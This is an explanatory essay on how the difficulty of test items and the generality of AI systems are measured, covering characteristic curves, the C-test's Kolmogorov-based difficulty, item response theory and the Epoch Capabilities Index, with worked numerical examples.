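For C, M is 4²/2 = 8, so the spread S is √(16 − 16) = 0 and the generality is infinite. For D, M is 0.45 × 10²/2 = 22.5, so S is √(45 − 20.25) ≈ 4.97 and the generality is about 0.20. The system that solves only items with difficulties between 6 and 10 has the same area as C, but its M is 32 and its spread is √(64 − 16) ≈ 6.9.

If the area Ψ is the mean difficulty at which a system begins to fail on the ladders, then 2M is the mean square of that difficulty, and 2M − Ψ² is its variance. For a falling curve, spread is therefore the standard deviation of that difficulty. C always begins to fail at 4, so its spread is 0. The 2018 report proves the special case that a curve following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ has a spread of σ, provided that it lies well away from difficulty 0. For a logistic curve under the same condition, the spread is about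 1.81/a, so a steeper slope means a smaller spread.

"Generality" is a slightly surprising name for this measure, because in ordinary speech a general system is one that handles many subjects, and the formula has no term for subjects. The argument for the name is that a system which solves everything up to some difficulty has left no subject out. In practice, the measure covers only the kinds of item on the test, so a pocket calculator gets perfect generality on a test made up entirely of multiplication problems.

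A perfectly general system that solves one item also solves every easier one. Of two perfectly general systems, the one with the larger area under its curve solves everything the other solves. Among items with difficulty below 10, an item's difficulty doesn't help predict whether D will solve it.

A flat curve like D's can arise in two ways. D might solve each item on a random 45% of attempts, or it might always solve the same 45% of items and never the rest, perhaps because it has mastered some subjects and knows nothing of others. Hernández-Orallo wanted generality to describe only the second kind of unevenness, so he used the threshold on expected results to remove the first. With a threshold of 70%, the erratic D has an area of 0 and the specialised D keeps its area of 4.5. Distinguishing the two requires several attempts at each item.

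A system whose area nearly fills the scale can't have a large spread, so for comparisons across tests Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalised generality γ that runs from −1 to 1. γ is 1 for a step curve, 0 for a flat curve, and −1 for a system that solves only the hardest items. If q is the top of the scale, a flat curve has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ), and γ comes from the relative difference between this value and the system's own squared spread. The formula as printed takes the square root of a negative number for any curve more compact than a flat one, so one has to take the root of the absolute value and then restore the sign.

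### Results for people, animals and machines

The 2021 paper applies area and spread to a wide range of old and new data. This table gives the mean normalised generality for some of the groups, and the correlation between generality and capability across the individuals or systems within each.

| Test | Solvers | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
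| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Scent memory | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, neighbour scale | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers, decision-tree scale | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |

In the maze test, people had to find the route through a lattice that collected the most dots. The 23 mazes ranged in difficulty from 8.88 to 19.41. Previous work had linked difficulty to maze size, dot density and the number of steps. Capability and generality were almost unrelated. About 13% of participants had a generality below 0, meaning they did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some of them had a strategy, such as staying near the middle, that worked only for certain mazes. Since each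 person did only 23 mazes, carelessness on a few easy ones may also explain some of these results.

The letter-series test is the best illustration of why the paper uses an area. Solvers had to continue a series of letters or fill in a gap, and a measure of computational complexity supplied the difficulties. One machine, called repdiff, works with arithmetic progressions. Its curve of success against difficulty was shaped like the teeth of a saw, so that its slope could not sensibly be compared with a person's. Next to it the paper plots the much smoother curve of one human participant. The machine had the larger area and the human had the higher generality. (The text describes 35 items, while the caption to these two curves says 25.)

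Repdiff's curve looks like a saw because the program could solve hard series that followed the kind of pattern it was built for, but failed on easy series with other patterns. Both programs of this type had capabilities between 11 and 12, with lower generality than most of the people. The programs that gave the same letter whatever the question had the lowest capabilities. They also had low generality, except for the one that always answered "a", which happened to be the solution to a few easy items. This exception shows that where chance successes fall on the difficulty scale can matter as much as how many there are. MagicHaskeller, which writes short programs from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, was in the middle of the human range for both capability and generality.

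The rats had up to 71 scents to remember. Researchers usually score this task by counting correct choices in a row from the start, which makes sense if a rat's memory works perfectly up to a limit and then fails. But the ten curves were close to flat. The rats' accuracy declined slightly early on, and they kept succeeding well beyond any plausible limit, so it's doubtful that the task measures memory span.

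Object recognition gave the highest correlation in the table, 0.92. Solvers saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People came first in both capability and generality, and both people and macaques succeeded more than 60% of the time on the easiest images, which none of the neural networks managed consistently. But the correlation deserves little weight, because it rests on eight group averages and the images covered a narrow range of difficulty. Strong solvers were still doing well on the hardest images, where their curves had to end in a steep drop, which produces high generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up might have caused the correlation.

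The most capable iris program was not the most general. On the neighbour scale, the most capable program was a neural network, with an area of 0.797 and a spread of 0.194. The most general was a decision tree combined with a simple probabilistic classifier, with an area of 0.525 and a spread of 0.113. The two leading programs were much closer on the decision-tree scale, where the most capable, a linear discriminant, had an area of 4.80 and a spread of 0.379, and the most general, a support vector machine, had an area of 4.65 and a spread of 0.368.

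The most striking example of a strong player with low generality comes from chess. The 2018 report plots curves for the twelve programs in the 2005 computer world championship, using each opponent's final score as its difficulty. The winner, Zappa, beat every program except Fute, which drew with it and finished last. Zappa had by far the largest area, 10.12, but its generality of 0.28 was the third lowest. A middling program called Jonny had an area of 5.62 and a generality of 1.11. Zappa's low generality was mostly due to the half-point it dropped against Fute, since a perfect record would have made its curve a step. With so few items per solver, a single result can change the spread considerably.

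### How far capability and generality come apart

The separation between capability and generality is well supported for individual solvers, since some capable solvers fail some easy problems and some less capable ones do not. The evidence across whole groups is more mixed. Apart from object recognition, the correlations in the table lie between −0.32 and 0.32, so capability is a weak predictor of generality in the other groups.

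Hernández-Orallo and colleagues connect this to an old dispute over Spearman's law of diminishing returns. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that results on different tests had a mean correlation of 0.47 among people of normal ability and 0.78 among people of low ability, as if general intelligence mattered less to abler people. Applied to the new measures, the law would predict that generality falls as capability rises, and only the iris data on the neighbour scale clearly fit. Hernández-Orallo's 2019 study, which used correlations between tasks as Spearman had, found no sign of the law in a video-game competition or in a population of simple simulated agents. The 2021 result is weaker evidence about Spearman's claim than the 2019 study, because it measures the generality of each solver rather than correlations across a group.

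The paper also suggests that people tend to be more general than other animals and AI systems. Its results on letter series and object recognition support this, but it also compared people with simple reinforcement-learning programs across 140 experiments and found that the two had similar capability and the programs were more general. None of the systems tested was a large language model, though Zhou and colleagues later applied the area to such models.

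What worries me less than the sample is something in the measure itself.

Low generality can mean that a system's performance is uneven, or that the difficulty function puts the items in the wrong order for that system. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat the group means as a sign of how well a difficulty function explains the solvers' behaviour. On that reading, the low figures for the mazes and the rats are partly evidence against the difficulty scales.

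*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) uses results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs search for rewards in a simulated arena. It plots each program's success against two features of the task instead of one. A program called Juohmaru succeeded 54% of the time and failed mainly on the objectively hardest tasks. Another, y-yang, succeeded 70% of the time, but its failures formed a strange diagonal across the plot. Its results depended more on the size of the reward than on the distance to it, which suggests that it was better at finding its way than at seeing. Y-yang's results would look erratic if plotted against distance alone, and much more orderly if plotted against size.

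## Difficulty calculated from the task itself: the C-test

The C-test is a set of letter-series puzzles. A computer calculates each puzzle's difficulty from the rule behind the series, so no person or machine has to attempt the puzzle first. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced the test in 1998. The C stands for comprehension, which they understood as finding a pattern that accounts for every letter of a series. Thurstone had already used letter series in his studies of intelligence, as *On the definition of a general learning system with user-defined operators* (2013) mentions.

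### The complexity of a rule

The calculation starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. A million alternating 1s and 0s have low complexity, because a very short program prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce it. With ℓ(p) for the length of a program p, the definition is

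K(x) = min ℓ(p), over all programs p that print x

Nobody can compute K in general. A short program may run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling whether it will ever print the string. The C-test therefore uses a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the number of steps t(p) that the program takes:

Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)], over the same programs

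A computer can calculate this, because it can abandon any program once its length and running time add up to more than the best total so far.

The logarithm comes from treating difficulty as search. Suppose a solver knows nothing about series and looks for the rule by running every possible program, giving each program half as much time for every extra bit of length. It finds a program of length ℓ that needs t steps after a total of roughly 2^ℓ × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that total is ℓ + log₂ t. Kt therefore measures the effort of finding the rule without prior knowledge, and each extra unit of Kt doubles that effort.

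Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, print three series from the test:

- Difficulty 9: a, d, g, j, … (answer: m)
- Difficulty 12: a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (answer: g)
- Difficulty 14: c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … (answer: d)

An invented programming language shows how the numbers for the first two could be calculated. The language stores two letters, both starting at a, and works on one at a time. It has five instructions: *write* the current letter, move it to the *next* letter of the alphabet, move it *back* one letter (a becomes z), *switch* to the other letter, and *repeat* from the beginning. Each instruction counts as one unit of length.

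The easy series needs five instructions: write, next, next, next, repeat. The program writes one letter every five steps and reaches the missing m at step 21. Since log₂ 21 is about 4.4, the difficulty is 5 + 4.4 = 9.4.

The harder series interleaves two simpler ones, a, z, y, x going backwards and a, c, e, g going forwards by twos. Its program needs eight instructions: write, back, switch, write, next, next, switch, repeat. The program reaches the missing g at step 28, and adding log₂ 28, about 4.8, to the eight instructions gives a difficulty of 12.8. These totals are close to the published 9 and 12 by luck, because a different language would give different numbers.

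A series' difficulty depends on the language. If we add a sixth instruction, "jump three letters", the easy series needs three instructions and 13 steps, so its difficulty drops from 9.4 to 6.7, while the harder series stays at 12.8. A theorem limits this dependence by guaranteeing that the Kolmogorov complexities of a string on any two general-purpose machines differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but C-test series have about ten letters or fewer, and for them it can be as large as the difficulties.

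### Choosing the series

A short series usually has several possible continuations, so Hernández-Orallo kept a series only if no rule about as simple as its simplest one gave a different continuation. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which proposes a C-test for language models, gives an example of a series that passes this check and one that fails. The series a, b, c, a passes because every short program that fits it continues with b. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two rules of about equal length predict different letters. "Write the nth letter n times" predicts another c, and "write one a and then every letter twice" predicts d.

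This filter also makes the choice of programming language matter less, though Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that it only reduces the problem.

The finished test covered difficulties from 7 to 14. Series below 7 looked trivial, and those above 14 were difficult even for the test's makers (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*).

### How people did

People solved fewer series as the computed difficulty rose, and those who did well also tended to do well on an IQ test. The average success rate across the range was about 41% (the area of 2.86 given earlier, divided by seven units of difficulty). *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* describes success as very small "from difficulty 8 on". This presumably refers to the hardest series, since the note elsewhere numbers the eight levels from 1 to 8, and would then be consistent with the 41% average.

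Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the correlation with IQ results high, but they give neither a coefficient nor the number of people tested, so its strength is hard to judge. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo admit to "an amateur experimentation procedure" and add that results on many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. The falling curve is more relevant here because it links a difficulty calculated in advance to what people could do, though it covers only one kind of puzzle and a narrow range of difficulty.

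### A small program that passes

In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it began as a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work. To solve number and letter series, it tried a set of familiar patterns such as arithmetic progressions, squares and Fibonacci sequences. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that it could score slightly better than people on the C-test and that it solved some of the series with high computed difficulty.

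Before the C-test, Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky had simulated how people complete letter series. One version of their program solved 13 of 15 problems, outscoring 10 of the 12 people compared with it.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote that the result did not affect the mathematical link between series puzzles and inductive reasoning but seriously weakened the case for using such puzzles as a general test of machine intelligence. They rejected the obvious fix of keeping only the questions that machines currently fail. Such a test would resemble the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and its makers would have to replace the questions whenever programs improved. They wanted a broader test that also checks for abilities nearly all people share, such as planning and deciding what to pay attention to, which completing a series doesn't require.

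I think the objection raises two problems. The first is about what the C-test measures, and the reply deals with it by giving up the claim that completing series amounts to intelligence. The second, about the difficulty scale, remains unresolved. Kt measures the effort of a solver that starts from nothing, but Sanghi and Dowe's program started with a list of patterns. The series a, d, g, j is very easy for a solver that already has an instruction for jumping three letters.

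Difficulty computed from a series alone can be a poor guide to how hard a particular solver finds it, because people also use what they already know. The series J, F, M, A, M, J, J has no simple rule in the invented language, so a program would have to store the letters one by one, but anyone who recognises the initials of the months can continue it at once.

### From series to interactive tasks

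In a series puzzle, the rule that generates the letters is also the solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. In most other tasks, the rules differ from the solution and can be much more complex. For example, a video game may have thousands of lines of code and still give a top score to a player who holds down one button.

Hernández-Orallo's generalisation of the C-test, published in 2014 and 2015, therefore measures the solution. A *policy* is a program that determines how a solver acts, and the difficulty of a task is the length of the shortest policy that does well enough:

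h(task) = min L(policy), over all policies with an expected result of at least 1 − ε

Here L is length in bits, results run from 0 to 1, and ε is a tolerance that the examiner chooses. Suppose the best policies for some task are these:

| Length of policy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 1.00 |

The difficulty is 12 with a tolerance of 0.1 and 8 with a tolerance of 0.3. With no tolerance it is 30, because only the longest policy is perfect. Without some tolerance, a very good policy with one small flaw would not count as a solution. A task on which random behaviour does well enough is easy under this definition, since Hernández-Orallo treats a random policy as a simple one.

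The definition doesn't suit a single question, because the shortest policy for "What is 48 × 67?" may just write 3216 without being able to multiply. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) therefore bases the difficulty of one instance on the wider task, such as multiplying any two numbers, for which memorising the answers wouldn't work.

### The bound on an agent's curve

When difficulty is defined by the length of a policy, every agent's characteristic curve reaches zero. An agent whose own program is 80 bits long, for example, fails every task above difficulty 80. If it did well enough on such a task, its program would be an acceptable policy of 80 bits, and the task's difficulty would be at most 80. The area under the agent's curve is therefore finite, even if the examiner sets no maximum difficulty.

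The proof uses little more than the definition, and the bound can be very loose. A language model with 14 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 224 billion bits, so the bound rules out success only on extraordinarily difficult tasks. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a maximum difficulty of 200 would be enough in practice, since searching among policies of 200 bits without prior knowledge is already very hard.

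The bound also fails when difficulty includes running time, as it does in the C-test. Hernández-Orallo (2015) explains in *C-tests revisited* that a very short policy may solve a very difficult task by running for an enormous number of steps. If a 20-bit agent solves a task in 2^60 steps and no policy does better, the task has difficulty 20 + 60 = 80, far above the agent's length of 20 bits. A limit on steps restores a bound. If the examiner stops every agent after 2^30 steps, the 20-bit agent can't succeed above difficulty 50.

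### Weighting tasks or weighting difficulties

To give an agent a single score, an examiner has to decide how much each task counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed weighting every task by 2^(−K), where K is the task's Kolmogorov complexity. Under this *universal prior*, each extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count the most. The C-test instead fixes the levels of difficulty, then draws series at random within each level. If every level has the same weight, the score is the area under the curve of the agent's results plotted against difficulty.

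The two methods can give conflicting results for the same pair of agents. Suppose there is one task type at each of four levels, and each type's complexity equals its difficulty. The universal prior then gives the levels weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

| Success rate at difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Equal weights | Universal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.725 |
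| Agent F | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.606 |

F has the larger area because it keeps succeeding on difficult tasks, but E leads under the universal prior because it is better at the two easiest levels, which receive most of the weight.

The effect grows on a longer scale. If one agent solves everything up to difficulty 20 and another everything up to difficulty 40, the second has twice the area but leads by less than one millionth under the same prior. Hernández-Orallo finds such a measure counterintuitive because examiners usually want difficult problems to count at least as much as easy ones.

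The prior doesn't always give easy levels so much more weight, because a level may contain many tasks. Suppose programs consist of 4-bit characters, with one of the 16 characters reserved to mark the end. Each extra character multiplies the number of programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16. If every program is the shortest for its own task, the total weight falls by only a sixteenth with each extra character. If the four levels are program lengths of one to four characters, F leads E under the universal prior too.

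Two examiners who both use a universal prior could therefore disagree about which agent is better merely because they encode programs differently. Each extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight, so a task whose complexity is ten bits higher under one encoding counts 1,024 times less there. Hernández-Orallo argues that the choice of reference machine can turn the prior into almost any measure of performance.

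Equal weights across levels avoid this problem, but the examiner still has to choose tasks within each level. A C-test level has a finite number of series, so the examiner can draw them with equal probability. This is impossible when an interactive level contains infinitely many tasks with equally short solutions. Hernández-Orallo therefore uses the universal prior within each interactive level. It can still give some tasks much more weight than others, but it can't make easy levels count more than hard ones.

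### The cost of independence

The main advantage of computed difficulty is that it doesn't depend on who else took the test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that this matters more for machines than for people, because there is no natural population of machines to average over. A programmer can easily build a machine that fails easy items and solves hard ones, and testing a few hundred copies of it would reverse the usual difficulty statistics but would not change the computed difficulty.

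Calculating difficulty this way takes a lot of computation. Critics whose figures Hernández-Orallo quotes say that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than 2 trillion programs. He replies that test makers need to do this only once, before anyone takes the test, and that a few items of known difficulty are worth more than thousands of useless ones. This reply works for letter series but doesn't help much with tasks like repairing a large piece of software or writing a legal brief, where an exhaustive search of possible policies is infeasible. A known solution to such a task gives only an upper limit on its difficulty, since a much shorter one may exist.

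### Computed complexity and language models

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by estimating the complexity of short strings from the results of running a very large set of small programs. It combines these estimates to cover longer strings, and applies the method to number sequences for AI models.

In one experiment, time-series forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. Lag-Llama did best on sequences with a recursive pattern, with 70% of its predictions correct, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the same as guessing. All the models did about equally badly on random sequences, as expected. With sequences of larger numbers, predictions became less accurate as complexity rose.

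General-purpose language models were instead asked to write a formula or program that generates a given sequence. Their answers became longer and harder to compress as the sequences became more complex, and some just reproduced the sequence. A program that prints a stored list contains no rule for generating it, so this test can detect a failure that checking only the output would miss. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models perform.

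The decline in accuracy fits the idea that computed complexity predicts difficulty for machines, but it is weak evidence for this particular measure. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues deliberately chose three groups of sequences that also rose in complexity by ordinary statistical measures, so a model that simply does worse on irregular data would show the same decline. A better experiment would test whether models still do better on sequences generated by shorter rules when all the sequences are equally irregular by statistical measures.

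## Difficulty estimated from other systems' results

Counting how many systems complete a large software repair gives a measure of its difficulty, even though nobody can compute its shortest solution. Item response theory uses a table of successes and failures to estimate both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each system. The method works for any task that a system can pass or fail, but the estimated difficulties and abilities all depend on which systems took the test.

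### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

If we knew how hard the items were, we could find a system's ability by trying values in the logistic formula until the expected number of successes matched the actual number. We could find the difficulties from known abilities in the same way. When we know neither, we usually start from a guess and alternate between the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

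Take three systems and four items, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| System H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| System J | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If every slope is 1, a reasonable first guess at each system's ability is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of items it solves. This gives −1.10 for G, 0 for H and 1.10 for J. Two of the three systems solve item 1, which fits a difficulty of −0.83, because the formula then gives 0.43 + 0.70 + 0.87 = 2.00 expected successes. Item 2, which two systems also solve, gets the same difficulty, and items 3 and 4, which only J solves, get 0.83.

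With these difficulties, the best abilities are −1.27, 0 and 1.27. After a few more rounds the abilities settle at −1.29, 0 and 1.29, and the difficulties at −0.87 and 0.87. The fitted probabilities of success are:

| | Items 1 and 2 | Items 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| H | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| J | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Each system's four probabilities add up to the number of items it solved. J failed item 1, which had a one-in-ten chance of happening under these estimates. If J had solved all four items, no finite ability would fit best, because a higher one would always fit slightly better. Twelve answers are far too few for a real estimate.

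### A scale without a zero

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty moves G, H and J to 3.71, 5 and 6.29, and the items to 4.13 and 5.87. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so every probability in the table stays the same. Both scales therefore fit the answers equally well, and the analyst chooses where to put zero.

This is a problem for the area under the curve, which is measured from difficulty 0. On the original scale, the exact formula for a logistic curve gives areas of 0.24 for G and 1.53 for J, so J's is about 6.3 times as large. On the shifted scale, the areas are 3.73 and 6.29, and J's is only 1.7 times as large. An area measured from zero has a fixed meaning when zero difficulty means something, such as no scents to remember, but zero difficulty has no such meaning here.

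The shift doesn't change the differences in ability between systems. J is 2.58 above G on both scales, and the area between their curves, taken over all difficulties including negative ones, is also 2.58. So we can say how far J is ahead of G, but not how many times more able it is.

The unit is arbitrary as well if the slopes can vary. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. Multiplying every ability, difficulty and slope by −1 also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it ranks the weakest system highest. An analyst therefore has to fix the zero, unit and direction of the scale before comparing two fits.

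### Video games as test items

An early application to AI came from Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, which they had released as a preprint in 2018. They treated video games as items and game-playing programs as solvers, and used two collections of results:

- The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of games for the Atari 2600 console. They gathered the published scores of about 40 learning techniques on 49 games, and counted a score at or above human level as a success.
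- The General Video Game AI competition tests programs on games they haven't seen before. They used 23 programs from the 2015 contest, which played 49 games at five levels, five times each. Winning at least as often as losing counted as a success.

Some games were excluded because every system got the same result on them. On Atari, every technique reached human level at Krull, and none did at seven other games, including Ms. Pacman and Montezuma. That left 41 Atari games and 154 versions of the competition games. A standard statistics package then estimated a difficulty and a slope for each game and an ability for each program.

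The abilities put the systems in almost the same order as their average scores, so for ranking alone the exercise gained little. The slopes told more. For 4 Atari games and 6 competition games the slope was negative, meaning that the weaker programs succeeded more often than the stronger ones. (Item 1 in the small example would also get a negative slope if we let slopes vary, since only J fails it.)

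Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo discuss Tennis, which had the highest difficulty of the Atari games, 8.22, and a slope of −0.13. They suggest that a program can avoid heavy losses in Tennis by never serving, which would favour simple behaviour. But under the logistic formula, a program of ability 0, the middle of the scale, has a success probability of about 0.74, so the fitted values don't describe a hard game. For one version of the competition game Factory Manager, with a difficulty of 20.9 and a slope of −0.15, the probability is about 0.96. When the slope is negative, the difficulty is still the ability at which the probability of success is one half, but that probability falls as ability rises. Most programs lie on the side where they are likely to succeed, so the difficulty doesn't indicate how hard the game is.

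A negative slope can come from the game itself, for instance if luck decides the result, or from a gap in the strong programs' abilities. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn against simply deleting such games, because the programs would then look more general than they are.

They measured generality with a formula that predates the spread described above. The formula adds up the variances of a program's scores within each band of difficulty and inverts the total. The correlation between ability and generality was −0.16 on Atari and −0.03 in the competition, which they took as a sign that progress hadn't reduced generality. The evidence is weak, because their plots used as few as four bands of difficulty and left out the games with negative slopes.

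### Whole benchmarks as items

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the same idea to language models on a much larger scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. GPT-2 and GPT-4, for example, can't both get informative scores on one benchmark, because GPT-2 would score zero on a test hard enough for GPT-4.

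An item here is a whole benchmark, and the result is a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is steep when its questions are about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This differs slightly from Thurstone's even chance of solving a task, because a model can score 50% by always solving the same half of the questions.

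Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so the benchmarks are connected through the models they share, and the fit leaves out any model with three scores or fewer. To fix the scale, they set the slope of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On this scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

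For the public index, Epoch AI rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. If C₁ and C₂ are the capabilities of those two models, any other model's index is

130 + 20 × (C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

The formula gives 146.7 for OpenAI's o3, using the paper's values of 2.51 for o3 and 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with a score of 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step before answering.

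A single scale hides specialisation. The fit predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which requires working with images, it predicted scores that were too high for several Claude models and too low for Gemini models. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

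Splitting a benchmark into two halves would double the weight of its questions, even though the systems' answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues note this drawback of using average scores instead of results on individual questions. They accepted it because only averages are published for many benchmarks.

### Scores that move without new answers

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, and says that a model's value may shift slightly even when its own results haven't changed. Between the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and the September 2026 edition, the index for OpenAI's o3 rose from 146.76 to 147.06, and the index for OpenAI's o1 rose from 142.3 to 142.7. These shifts are well inside the margins of error (o3's 90% interval in the later table is 145.34 to 148.51), and new scores for o3 itself may account for part of its change. But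 they are consistent with a model's value depending partly on other models' results.

A new estimate for either fixed model can also change the other models' scores. If new data raised the estimate of GPT-5's underlying capability from 2.65 to 2.70 and nothing else changed, GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition, but o3 would drop from 146.7 to 145.7. A frontier model with a capability of 3.35 would drop by about two points, because it lies well beyond both fixed models and the error grows with distance.

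Adding a fourth system, L, to the small example changes the estimates for the other three. L solves items 3 and 4 but fails items 1 and 2, so two of the four systems now solve each item, and all four items get a difficulty of 0. The abilities of G, H and J become −1.10, 0 and 1.10. J's lead over G shrinks from 2.58 to 2.20, and H's chance of solving item 1 drops from 0.71 to 0.50, although G, H and J have given no new answers.

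L has this effect because problems that are hard for the other systems are easy for it. If one ability per system and one difficulty per problem explained all the answers, adding a system would add only random error, and comparisons would not depend systematically on which other systems took the test. Rasch required his model to have this property. Changing the set of systems and seeing how much the estimates move is therefore also a rough check on whether a single scale suits the data.

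### The objection from rivals and filtered questions

When difficulty is estimated from other systems' results, a program's measured ability at a single-player game can change because somebody else submitted another program, which is odd. Hernández-Orallo calls this dependence critical for AI in the section on the method's limits in *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024). AI systems have no natural population, which was already an argument for the C-test's computed difficulties. The set of systems in use changes whenever a company releases ten variants of one model, and last year's systems are mostly no longer used.

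The tutorial adds that the reasoning becomes circular in adversarial testing, where people choose questions because current models fail them. Suppose two equally able models, M and N, each solve half of 1,000 candidate questions, and their successes are unrelated. The makers of a benchmark keep the 500 questions that M fails. M then scores 0% and N scores 50%, so the joint fit gives N a much higher ability. If the makers instead keep only the 250 or so questions that both models fail, the benchmark looks extremely hard. A third model of the same ability, whose failures are unrelated to theirs, would still solve about half of it.

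The difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate even without such filtering, because their makers want them to be hard and few models have done well on them yet. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.65 scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty would be 4.60 if its slope were 2, but 3.62 if its slope were 4. We can't tell which is right from a single low score, and a few more scores near zero help little. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates should improve once models start to score in the middle of the range, but by then the benchmark will no longer be measuring only the frontier.

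### Anchors and large samples

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend estimating the item parameters once, using them to score new systems, and re-estimating them only from time to time, so that adding a new system doesn't change the ability estimates of the other systems. They also suggest calibrating with systems whose strength the researcher controls. An earlier study did this with random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees, and measured ability by the number of trees.

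Fixing the abilities of two models, as Epoch does, is a weaker remedy. After L joins the small example, we could stretch the scale until G and J are back at −1.29 and 1.29. H would be at 0, as before, and a table of abilities would show no change. But H's chance on item 1 would still be 0.50 instead of 0.71, so the same ability would no longer mean the same chance of success on the same item.

Frozen item parameters can become outdated, because they record how hard the items were for an older population of systems. If new systems do long calculations easily but struggle with everyday common sense, a scale calibrated on older programs will still rank the wrong items as hardest.

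A large and varied sample of models also helps, because one more model among 179 has little influence on the estimates. Ho and colleagues tested the influence of the benchmarks by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random selection of benchmarks removed. The estimated rate of progress had a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the values between 0.43 and 0.64, compared with 0.55 from the full data. Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale also made little difference.

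They then compared benchmarks on which major AI companies report scores with other benchmarks. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equivalent to about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These checks make it unlikely that the overall trend comes from a few odd benchmarks. They provide less evidence about errors that all benchmarks or all models share. Current language models learn from overlapping data with similar methods, so 179 of them provide less information than 179 unrelated systems would. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had a similar problem with Atari results and removed those that correlated above 0.99 with others.

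### Predicting difficulty from the features of a task

A more ambitious approach is to learn what makes items hard. In an example from Lalor and colleagues, 316184915 + 269435716 is hard and 111111111 + 333333333 is easy, though the numbers are equally long, because the second sum needs no carrying and repeats the same digits. In a linear logistic test model, experts list such features, and each feature gets a weight fitted to the data. An item's difficulty is the weighted sum of its features, so it can be calculated for a new item before any system has tried it.

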